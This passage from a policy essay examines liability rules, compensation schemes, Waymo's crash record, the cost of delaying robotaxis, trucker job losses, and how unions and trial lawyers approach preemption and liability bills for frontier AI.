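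The lawsuit's clearest achievement was to bring out evidence. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) describes crash data that Tesla tried to keep from the court. The car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash, yet the company told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. Their expert recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers said the company had believed it did not have the data. The data showed that Autopilot was steering and had not warned McGee to take over. Police had investigated without obtaining it, so only the lawsuit made it public, more than six years after the crash.

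There is much less evidence that the verdict changed the car. Tesla had already added warnings and checks on driver attention in December 2023, when it recalled about two million vehicles after a NHTSA investigation. In early 2026 it stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, after the state's DMV threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars. Lawsuits may have added to the pressure, since lawyers and regulators used much of the same evidence. But no public record shows that Tesla changed its design because of the jury's decision.

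Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could hear them. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and injuring his brother, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). In 2025 the judge had let claims that Tesla misled buyers proceed, and had called the name Autopilot misleading. A settlement compensates the family and costs Tesla money, so it can still deter unsafe products, but a confidential one keeps the evidence private.

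Group lawsuits have been less successful. An appeals court undid a class action that accused Tesla of misleading customers about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. This leaves mostly individual claims, and few lawyers will spend six years on one unless someone has died or been severely injured.

### Paying victims without a lawsuit

Congress has already replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a compensation program. In the early 1980s, parents sued over a combined vaccine that they blamed for brain damage. Some manufacturers left the market and others raised their prices steeply. In 1986, Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began taking claims two years later.

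A family brings its claim against the federal government, and a special court decides it. The family doesn't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective. The court presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in an official table and appeared within a set time. Families claiming other injuries must prove the cause. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain, and $250,000 for a death. It pays lawyers' fees separately, often even when the family loses. It has paid out more than $5 billion, and has spent roughly a tenth as much on claimants' lawyers as on families. That is far cheaper than the system Polinsky and Shavell criticised, though contested claims can still take years.

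The programme does almost nothing to deter manufacturers from selling unsafe vaccines, because it is funded by a flat tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A manufacturer with a bad safety record pays the same tax as one with a good record. The pressure to make vaccines safe has to come instead from the Food and Drug Administration, which requires trials before a vaccine goes on sale. In the 1990s American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, so safety can improve without the threat of most lawsuits. But scientists had developed that vaccine while earlier lawsuits and public alarm were creating pressure for it.

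Driverless vehicles don't face anything like the FDA's trials, so a flat tax would suit them badly. Workers' compensation is a better model. Employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and larger employers pay higher premiums if their own workers are injured more often. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that workplace deaths would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation, a larger effect than most researchers have found for lawsuits. In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that once highly automated vehicles became common, their manufacturers should pay for the injuries they cause, without proof of a defect. This scheme would replace most injury suits.

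Suppose a company's robotaxis injure three cyclists equally badly, and only one finds a lawyer and wins $150,000. That cyclist keeps $40,000 and the others get nothing. If a fund instead paid each cyclist $100,000 and charged the company another $10,000 per claim for administration, the company would pay $330,000. All three cyclists would be better off, and the higher cost would give the company a stronger reason to prevent the next crash. The company would insist, though, on a rule for cyclists who caused their own injuries.

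A fund that replaced lawsuits would take most of these cases away from trial lawyers, and it would fail one of AAJ's conditions for a federal law, that it preserve people's legal rights. Trial lawyers would also have two good objections. Under a fund, perhaps nobody would have forced Tesla to produce its crash record, so the fund would need its own rule requiring companies to hand over a vehicle's data. A legislature can also let the payments lose their value. Congress has not raised the vaccine programme's $250,000 limits since 1986, and they would have to be about three times as high to match their value then.

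## Who gains and who pays when driverless vehicles are delayed?

The columnists Carney and de Rugy accused trial lawyers and unions of blocking safer cars. If a driverless service opens a year late, some people are hurt in crashes that it would have prevented, while the drivers it would have replaced keep their income. The seriousness of the columnists' charge depends on how much safer the vehicles are and how many miles they would have driven.

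### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

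| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404 over that distance. It is narrower for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169, probably because another driver usually runs into the robotaxi.

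Waymo's own researchers wrote most of the peer-reviewed papers behind this method. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but showed no improvement in Austin, where it had driven too little for the figure to mean much.

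The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from having a modern fleet.

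Waymo and IIHS agree closely on the percentage reduction in injury crashes but not on how often human drivers have them. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human-driver injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars operate, while IIHS uses police reports from the whole urban area. IIHS also left out Waymo's most minor crashes, so its rates are lower for both human drivers and Waymo, and the percentage reduction hardly changes. But the number of injuries a robotaxi service would prevent depends heavily on which benchmark is right.

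### What the record leaves out

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash between driverless and human-driven vehicles. The effect on injuries per mile is smaller, because Waymo also has fewer crashes. If its empty cars had injured people as often per crash as its occupied ones did, the reduction IIHS found would fall from 75% to 66%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injuries. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's figures show 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment.

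Fatal crashes are rare, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that the company would need to drive a billion miles for such a comparison. Waymo does not yet report a separate result for deaths.

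The record also covers only surface streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November, the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all its markets. Waymo said the incidents behind the order caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash rates. Most illegal passes of stopped school buses would not appear either. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that month and is examining whether an earlier software fix worked. A low crash rate doesn't excuse driving into a construction site, but it does mean that regulators can restrict the dangerous behaviour, as California did, without closing the service.

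Another objection is that a robotaxi usually replaces a taxi or an Uber, whose driver may be safer than the average motorist. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and the street-safety group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging but still recommends that companies compare themselves with professional drivers before the city licenses them. This is sensible, but nobody appears to have made the comparison with reliable data.

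None of these findings apply to Tesla, Zoox or the truck companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) described the lack of a common standard for companies' safety claims. IIHS wants the government to require every company to report its miles by month and location. Unions have a good case when they accuse those other companies of secrecy, but a weak one against Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* noted that anyone can download Waymo's crash data, and that outside reviewers have occasionally found errors in the reports.

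### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the lives lost to delay comes from *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The difference is 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay.

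RAND was right about the starting date, since Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It was too pessimistic about safety, at least for Waymo, whose cars were already far more than 10% safer in their first years. Adoption has been much slower than the headline figures might suggest. Waymo drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, which is less than 0.01% of American driving. The New Republic cited an S&P forecast that automated vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American light-vehicle market by 2035. Most of the lives saved in RAND's estimate are saved in decades when robots do most of the driving, so its figure of 26,000 a year is a poor guide to how many deaths a delay today would cause.

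Kalra and Groves also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and the end of Cruise showed that one crash can at least close a company. They mainly asked whether to allow vehicles that are only slightly safer than human drivers. Regulators have mostly not had to make that choice for robotaxis. They are more likely to face it with driverless trucks, which do not yet have a long enough record to show that they are even 10% safer than people.

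### A year's delay in Boston

Boston, where state law still keeps driverless cars out, is a useful test. The estimate below covers one year of a mature service because a one-year delay pushes back every later stage of growth by a year. Once the fleet has stopped growing, the total loss equals one year of service at full size.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi miles a year | 40 million | Waymo's weekly mileage in early 2026, divided among its five main areas |
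| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | IIHS, four cities |
| Injury crashes per million miles, robotaxis | 0.28 | IIHS, four cities |
| Human-driven miles replaced by each robotaxi mile | 1 | Simplification |
| Fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers | 2.2 | IIHS, four cities |
| Reduction in fatal crashes | 80% | Guess, from the reduction in injury crashes |
| Effect of snow and ice | None | Untested |

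On these assumptions, a one-year delay would mean about 48 more injury crashes and 0.7 more fatal ones in Boston. With Waymo's own crash rates, the estimate for injury crashes rises to 124. If half of the robotaxi miles were extra traffic, because cars circled empty or passengers would otherwise have taken the subway, the estimate of 48 falls to 19. If the drivers they replaced were also half as likely to crash as the average motorist, it falls to about 4. Delay probably does lead to more injuries, but the increase is in the dozens a year and could be close to zero.

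If a full-time ride-hailing driver covers 40,000 miles a year and earns $40,000 after expenses, 40 million robotaxi miles would replace 1,000 drivers with a combined income of $40 million. When a delay preserves that income, most of it is a transfer from passengers and Waymo rather than a loss to Boston as a whole, whereas the injuries are a net loss.

Trial lawyers gain very little from the same delay. If half of the 48 crashes led to claims worth $50,000 each, the lawyers' one-third share would be about $400,000, spread across the city's injury firms. Robotaxis would have to take over a far larger share of driving before lawyers had much reason to keep them out, which fits AAJ's habit of asking for liability rules instead of bans.

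### Which truckers would lose their jobs

In the most cited estimate for trucking, the sociologist Steve Viscelli put the loss at up to 294,000 driving jobs nationwide over 25 years (FleetOwner, 2018), or fewer than 12,000 a year. California has about an eighth of the country's population, so its share would be around 35,000 jobs. The Teamsters' figure of more than 200,000 employed drivers in the state is nearly six times as high.

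Automation threatens long-distance drivers most. Some are Teamsters who drive between freight terminals, in jobs that Heavy Duty Trucking counted among the industry's best paid. Most of the others haul full truckloads for non-union carriers, so a human-operator law would mainly protect drivers who don't pay dues to the union. That makes the Teamsters' campaign look somewhat less selfish, though its own members also have good jobs at risk.

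University of Michigan researchers found that new short-haul jobs would not fully replace the earnings long-haul drivers lost to automation, Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* (2022) reported. They estimated that automation could affect up to 94% of long-haul driving hours if self-driving trucks worked everywhere, but only about a tenth if they stayed in the Sun Belt. Median pay in 2024 was about $57,000 for tractor-trailer drivers and $44,000 for drivers of light delivery trucks, according to federal figures. A trucker who switched to light delivery would lose roughly $13,000 a year, though some would welcome sleeping at home.

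A more optimistic study for the US Department of Transportation concluded that long-haul trucking could automate without mass layoffs if drivers kept leaving the occupation at about the present rate, according to FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks*. Carriers would hire fewer replacements. But drivers often leave because they can easily find another trucking job or come back later. If vacancies became scarce, more drivers would probably stay, and departures would fall below the rate the study assumed.

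These estimates all predate regular driverless freight service, and there appears to be no newer national count. In *Autonomous Trucking*, D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) reviewed the research and interviewed experts, and concluded that people will remain integral to trucking whether the industry adopts driverless trucks, platoons or driver assistance. That conclusion doesn't settle how many people the industry will employ or what they will earn.

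### Who else gains from strict rules

A law requiring a human operator would protect drivers who own a single truck as much as it would protect Teamsters, because these owners compete on price and could not easily buy an automated truck. It would also protect carriers that rely on human drivers, although the American Trucking Associations has sided with the automation companies, presumably because its larger members expect to use the technology. Firms that sell platooning or driver assistance would gain too, since their products already need someone in the cab.

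Permit rules affect a different set of companies. California's requirement of a million test miles for trucks is a small barrier by itself. At the industry's average cost per mile, the testing costs about $2.3 million, roughly 1% of the cash Aurora uses in a quarter. Companies spend more on engineers to write the safety case and on years of operation without revenue. From 2028, robotaxi companies in California must also dispatch technicians immediately, and covering a city around the clock costs almost as much for 50 cars as for 500. Such rules favour Waymo over a newcomer, even though Waymo did not ask for them. A requirement to publish mileage would cost a small company very little and let a safe newcomer prove its record.

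### Did resistance stop the vehicles or move them?

California's ban on heavy automated trucks kept them out of the state, and companies built their networks in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona instead. Aurora and Kodiak received California permits within months of the ban's end, which suggests they had been waiting. But Texas also has mild winters and long, busy freight routes. Colorado allows driverless trucks too, yet no company is known to run a regular driverless freight service there or in many other permissive states. In most of these states, a law requiring a human operator would have delayed very little so far.

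Robotaxis have followed a similar pattern. New York City let Waymo's testing permit expire in March 2026. In Washington, D.C., council member Charles Allen introduced a bill to allow driverless taxis after the council had seemed ready to stall them. Meanwhile, Waymo opened in other cities. It has only about 3,000 to 4,000 cars, compared with nearly 120,000 for-hire vehicles in New York alone, so it can use cars in Tampa that it can't use in Boston. While the fleet is this small, closing a city to robotaxis mostly moves the safety benefit elsewhere. The national loss will grow once Waymo can build more cars than the open cities can use, and keeping New York closed would then matter most.

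### Paying the drivers directly

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute accused the Teamsters of using safety language to conceal a labour argument. He pointed out that the early union represented drivers of horse-drawn wagons and adapted when motor vehicles arrived, retraining its members and helping to write the new rules. The comparison understates the threat to drivers' jobs today, because a motor truck still needed a driver. Dalton also complained that the union's lawsuit does not ask for the missing economic study, although a win would in effect require one.

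The Teamsters would answer that safety and jobs are both legitimate reasons to act, and that nobody has offered their members a plan. A plan need not be expensive. Aurora's planned fleet could drive 40 million miles a year, which is the work of about 400 drivers at 100,000 miles each. Making up a $13,000 annual pay cut for each of them would cost $5.2 million a year, or 13 cents a mile, while removing the driver saves about $1 a mile. Aurora plans to charge carriers more than 85 cents of that dollar, leaving them less than 15 cents, so Aurora would have to bear part of the cost.

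Existing programmes are only partial models for a fund to support displaced drivers. Federal Trade Adjustment Assistance gave training and income support to workers who lost jobs to imports, but it did not cover jobs lost to automation and stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Transit workers have stronger protection, because a 1964 law requires agencies that take federal money to protect employees whose positions worsen as a result. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, Viscelli proposed training and support for truckers during the transition and wanted companies to treat local drivers as employees instead of contractors. The House highway bill would pay for training but not for lost wages. No company appears to have proposed a fund for displaced drivers, and no union appears to have offered to give up the human-operator requirement in exchange for one.

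## Are the same coalitions forming over frontier AI?

Unions and trial lawyers have both taken up frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, along with the chatbots that companies build on them. Both oppose federal laws that would override state laws, as they do for vehicles. AAJ also wants injured people to be able to sue AI developers, while unions care most about how employers use the technology. Some of their allies are new, including organisations founded to prevent AI disasters, which have no jobs or legal fees at stake.

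### Two safety bills in California

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, urged Governor Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, two days after vetoing the second human-operator bill for trucks. He objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Less than two weeks before vetoing SB 1047, he had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted for its own members, restricting digital copies of performers.

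A lighter law, SB 53, followed in September 2025. Large developers must now publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, endorsed it. Transport unions seem to have played little part, and the California Federation of Labor Unions put more effort into SB 7, which would have required a person to review an automated decision to fire or discipline a worker. Newsom vetoed SB 7 two weeks after signing SB 53. SB 7 was more like the truck bills than SB 53 was, because it would have kept a person in a task that software could do alone.

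### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on most state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, and 32 national unions wrote to senators asking them to remove the ban. They called the states "our last line of defense" because Congress had passed no meaningful AI rules. The federation's Transportation Trades Department publicised the letter. The Teamsters, who left the federation in 2005, campaigned separately. Their president, O'Brien, told Fox News readers that senators could not claim to support working people and then "vote to replace us with machines".

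Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and added exceptions. On June 30 the AFL-CIO urged senators to reject it, calling the new wording "dangerously worse than the original version" (AFL-CIO, 2025). Blackburn abandoned the deal that night, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban.

The Teamsters later took credit, telling members in a letter-writing campaign, *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, that the union had got the ban removed. Unions certainly helped, but 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also objected, and the ban lost its last chance of passing when Blackburn changed sides. After that, many senators who would have accepted the ban had no reason to vote for it, so the margin exaggerates how much opposition there was a day earlier.

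That autumn the ban's supporters tried to put it in the annual defence bill. The Teamsters warned that it would stop states from restricting AI in autonomous vehicles, so the union was partly defending its own human-operator bills. The AFL-CIO's president, Shuler (2025), also wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. Congress left it out of the bill, and President Trump responded on December 11 with an executive order. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list laws that might conflict with the administration's goals, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. Levy (2026) reports in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that state legislators in both parties kept passing AI laws.

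### What unions have opposed in 2026

The clearest test of the unions' position came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had asked for more data on stalled robotaxis, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes how the bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years. In return, large developers would face federal versions of the main state safety laws, including outside audits. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, and laws on labour, civil rights and privacy would remain in force.

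Union leaders rejected the Great American AI Act almost at once. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" and said the bill would give billionaires free rein. SEIU, the union behind California's robotaxi law, joined more than 130 groups in a letter opposing it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

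The draft requires audits and lets state attorneys general enforce them, so the "free rein" charge is hard to defend. A rule that a truck must carry a person concerns deployment, so the draft would probably have left it in place, along with a rule like SB 7. The unions had better reasons to distrust the draft. States could not have strengthened their own rules on model development while the federal law was in force, and companies might have argued that many workplace rules were in effect rules on development. Unions may also have seen no reason to compromise while they were winning outright.

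They do accept federal rules in principle. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO's technology institute and its allies asked Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, later signed on. Labour and AI-safety groups do cooperate, though in this case on workers' rights rather than catastrophic risk.

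### AAJ's objection to federal AI policy

AAJ's position on AI has been fairly stable since late 2023, when its then president, Domnick, made five recommendations to a Senate forum. Domnick said that injured people should be able to sue both AI developers and the businesses that use their systems. The other recommendations were that Congress should define which harms count, preserve state law, ban forced arbitration and class-action waivers, and keep AI outside Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Domnick cited the Cruise crash of the previous month as a reason to act.

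Four of the five resemble what AAJ asks for in vehicle bills. But AAJ welcomes product liability for chatbots, whereas Domnick complained that technology companies wanted to turn every driverless crash into a product liability case, which would be harder for victims to win than an ordinary negligence claim. Crash victims can already rely on a century of negligence law, so treating a crash caused by running a red light as a product case would only make the claim more expensive. A chatbot company can argue that its output is speech, or that software is a service and not a product, so classifying the chatbot as a product helps the victim.

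On July 31, 2026, AAJ filed comments against a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would treat it as unfair or deceptive for a company to steer its AI's answers towards undisclosed goals instead of what users expect. If a state required hiring software to avoid disadvantaging some group of applicants, a company that adjusted its model to comply could argue that the adjustment breaks federal law, and that federal law overrides the state rule. Lipsen, AAJ's chief executive, wrote that the proposal would limit states' ability to protect people and "provide remedies to the harms of AI".

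The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected the same day that obeying a state law is not deception and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws in this way. Precedent favours the objectors. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave almost no weight to a federal drug agency's statement that its labelling rules displaced state lawsuits. The FTC's statement threatens injury suits less than an act of Congress would, though it could still deter a state from legislating.

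### Chatbot bills and the missing duty of care

AAJ had spent the spring fighting a House bill on children's online safety that included rules for chatbots. The bill had a savings clause preserving state injury and product liability law, but American Association for Justice's *Oppose H.R. 7757* (2026) argued that the clause would fail. The bill would have overridden any state law that conflicted with it, and it expressly declined to impose a duty of care on platforms. A negligence claim requires a duty, so if a court found that a state-law duty conflicted with the bill, the claim would fail despite the savings clause. The bill also applied only when a company knew that a user was a child, while many state claims require only that it should have known.

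This argument is partly convincing. A federal law can state that it creates no duty of its own without abolishing duties under state law, and a judge could easily read the savings clause to protect them. But *Geier*, the airbag case, shows that a savings clause can fail when Congress or an agency has deliberately left companies a choice. AAJ's fix, a savings clause without broad conflict language around it, would remove the doubt, and anyone who truly wanted to preserve the suits would lose little by it.

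The Senate's version suited AAJ better. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records that the committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote on August 5. The Kids Online Safety Act had 75 Senate backers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026), and would impose the duty of care that the House bill left out. Lipsen wrote that all three bills contained language protecting most families' right to go to court.

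EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that senators removed the bill's private right of action, which would have let individuals sue over breaches of the act itself. Trial lawyers would normally want such a clause, but AAJ still celebrated. It apparently values keeping existing state claims above gaining a new federal one, which is consistent with its conduct over AV START in 2018.

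### Proposals to sue AI developers

Families have already sued chatbot makers under ordinary state law. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother alleged that a chatbot contributed to her teenage son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court let a product liability claim proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product.

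The AI LEAD Act would settle the second question. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* lists AAJ and the AI-safety group Encode AI among the bill's backers. People could sue in federal court over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. They would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. If the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from the business that used the system, which could then seek repayment from the developer.

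The Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act would also void contract terms that waive rights or rule out a forum, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary. That would defeat most forced arbitration. At the hearing where Durbin previewed the bill, a Texas mother testified that Character.AI had tried to force her case into arbitration and limit its liability to $100, relying on terms her son had accepted at 15. The New Jersey couple who lost their right to a jury because their daughter had ordered food faced the same problem.

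The bill's definition of an AI system covers any software that uses machine learning to make or assist decisions "in real or virtual environments", including software built into hardware. That appears to include a robotaxi's driving system. If Congress passed the bill as written, trial lawyers would gain the protection from robotaxi arbitration clauses that they have failed to get in any self-driving bill since 2017. Carmakers do not seem to have fought it publicly, perhaps because it has not come close to passing.

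In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state bill that would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A company could not defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, and a developer could not use contracts to pass its liability to business customers. Maryland's trial lawyers made a similar demand for driverless vehicles when they asked for a named, responsible company. *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026), a Law360 story, reported that 25 states were considering chatbot liability laws in April and that three had passed some protection.

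The newest proposals concern agents, AI systems that act on computers for their users. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A week earlier, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability over cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Like a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, the victim of a hack never accepted the company's terms.

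### Proposals to shield them

The Trump administration's legislative framework of March 2026, by contrast, favoured limiting developers' liability. As The Fulcrum summarised it, developers should not be responsible when someone else misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability that invites excessive lawsuits. Under that rule, if a criminal used a model to write software that shut down a hospital, patients could sue the criminal, who may be untraceable or penniless, but not the developer, even if a cheap safeguard would have stopped the attack. Ordinary product liability often holds makers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

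Developers reasonably reply that a general-purpose model has millions of uses and no company can foresee them all. A firm that releases its model openly also cannot withdraw it after a misuse. These points support limiting liability for developers who took sensible precautions, but a complete shield would protect even those who took none. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed something closer to that limit in 2025. Her proposal would give developers immunity for errors by professionals, such as doctors, who rely on their models, provided the developers published how the models work.

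Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three approaches: ordinary liability, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and no-fault compensation. The advocacy group (2026) also told senators that overriding state AI laws would repeat the mistake of Section 230 on a larger scale.

Congress appears not to have passed any of the federal proposals in the table by early December 2026.

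| Federal proposal | State AI laws | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the 2025 spending bill | Most barred for ten years, later five | General laws kept, with disputed exceptions |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Stronger ones kept | New right to sue; contract waivers void |
| White House framework, March 2026 | One national standard, with exceptions for child and consumer protection and public safety | No developer liability for others' misuse |
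| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Some overridden, stronger protections allowed | Duty of care for developers and users |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Those on model development overridden for three years | Common-law and product claims kept |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Overridden | Duty of care on catastrophic risks; effect on private suits unpublished |

Senator Blackburn, who helped end the 2025 ban, has drafted a bill whose broad savings clause would leave states a good deal of room, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

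### Can private people sue under the new state laws?

Frontier AI laws mostly do not let injured people sue over violations. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger, but the law gives injured members of the public no new right to sue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general and rules out private suits over breaches of its safety duties. The Illinois law, SB 315, appears to follow the same model. Trahan's office wrote that under a federal version, state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal Attorney General, but it did not mention any private right to enforce the standards.

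The three laws therefore gave trial lawyers no new kind of case, but they didn't remove any existing ones. A victim can still sue for negligence and show the jury that a developer ignored its own published safety plan. Evidence about earlier incidents will be harder to get, because California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. By contrast, anyone can download federal robotaxi crash data, and AAJ fought in June to keep it detailed. No comparable campaign has formed so far over AI incident reports.

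### A lawsuit against slowing down

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. In the vehicle cases, by contrast, lawyers sue companies for moving too fast.

The subscribers argue that they are paying for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. Antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses plus legal fees, so small losses across millions of subscriptions could add up to an enormous claim. But the subscribers must prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives don't amount to an agreement. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Without private messages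 or minutes of a meeting, the suit will probably fail.

The subscribers' case could still make companies more cautious about sharing safety plans. The Associated Press noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Lipsen lists "antitrust exemptions" among the things AAJ has been fighting in this Congress, but does not mention AI. If AAJ also opposes a waiver for AI safety, it will be protecting a right to sue while somewhat hindering coordination that might prevent harm. AAJ has no known role in the subscribers' case, and the trial lawyers who handle car crashes rarely bring antitrust suits.

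### Where the comparison holds

The coalitions match most closely over preemption. Companies want a single national rule, the first drafts they favour contain weak federal duties, and unions and trial lawyers defend the states. Some of the people are also the same, including John Thune, who sponsored AV START and is now Senate majority leader. He is negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would let the government block a dangerous model's release, create a duty of care and override state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described it as the most likely route to legislation in 2026.

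That duty of care could help or hurt trial lawyers, depending on who may enforce it and its effect on state law. If only the government can enforce it and the bill also displaces state duties, injured people could have less legal recourse than they do now, the danger AAJ identified in the House children's bill. If the bill leaves state claims alone, the federal duty would help injured people and their lawyers, since a jury could treat a breach as evidence of negligence.

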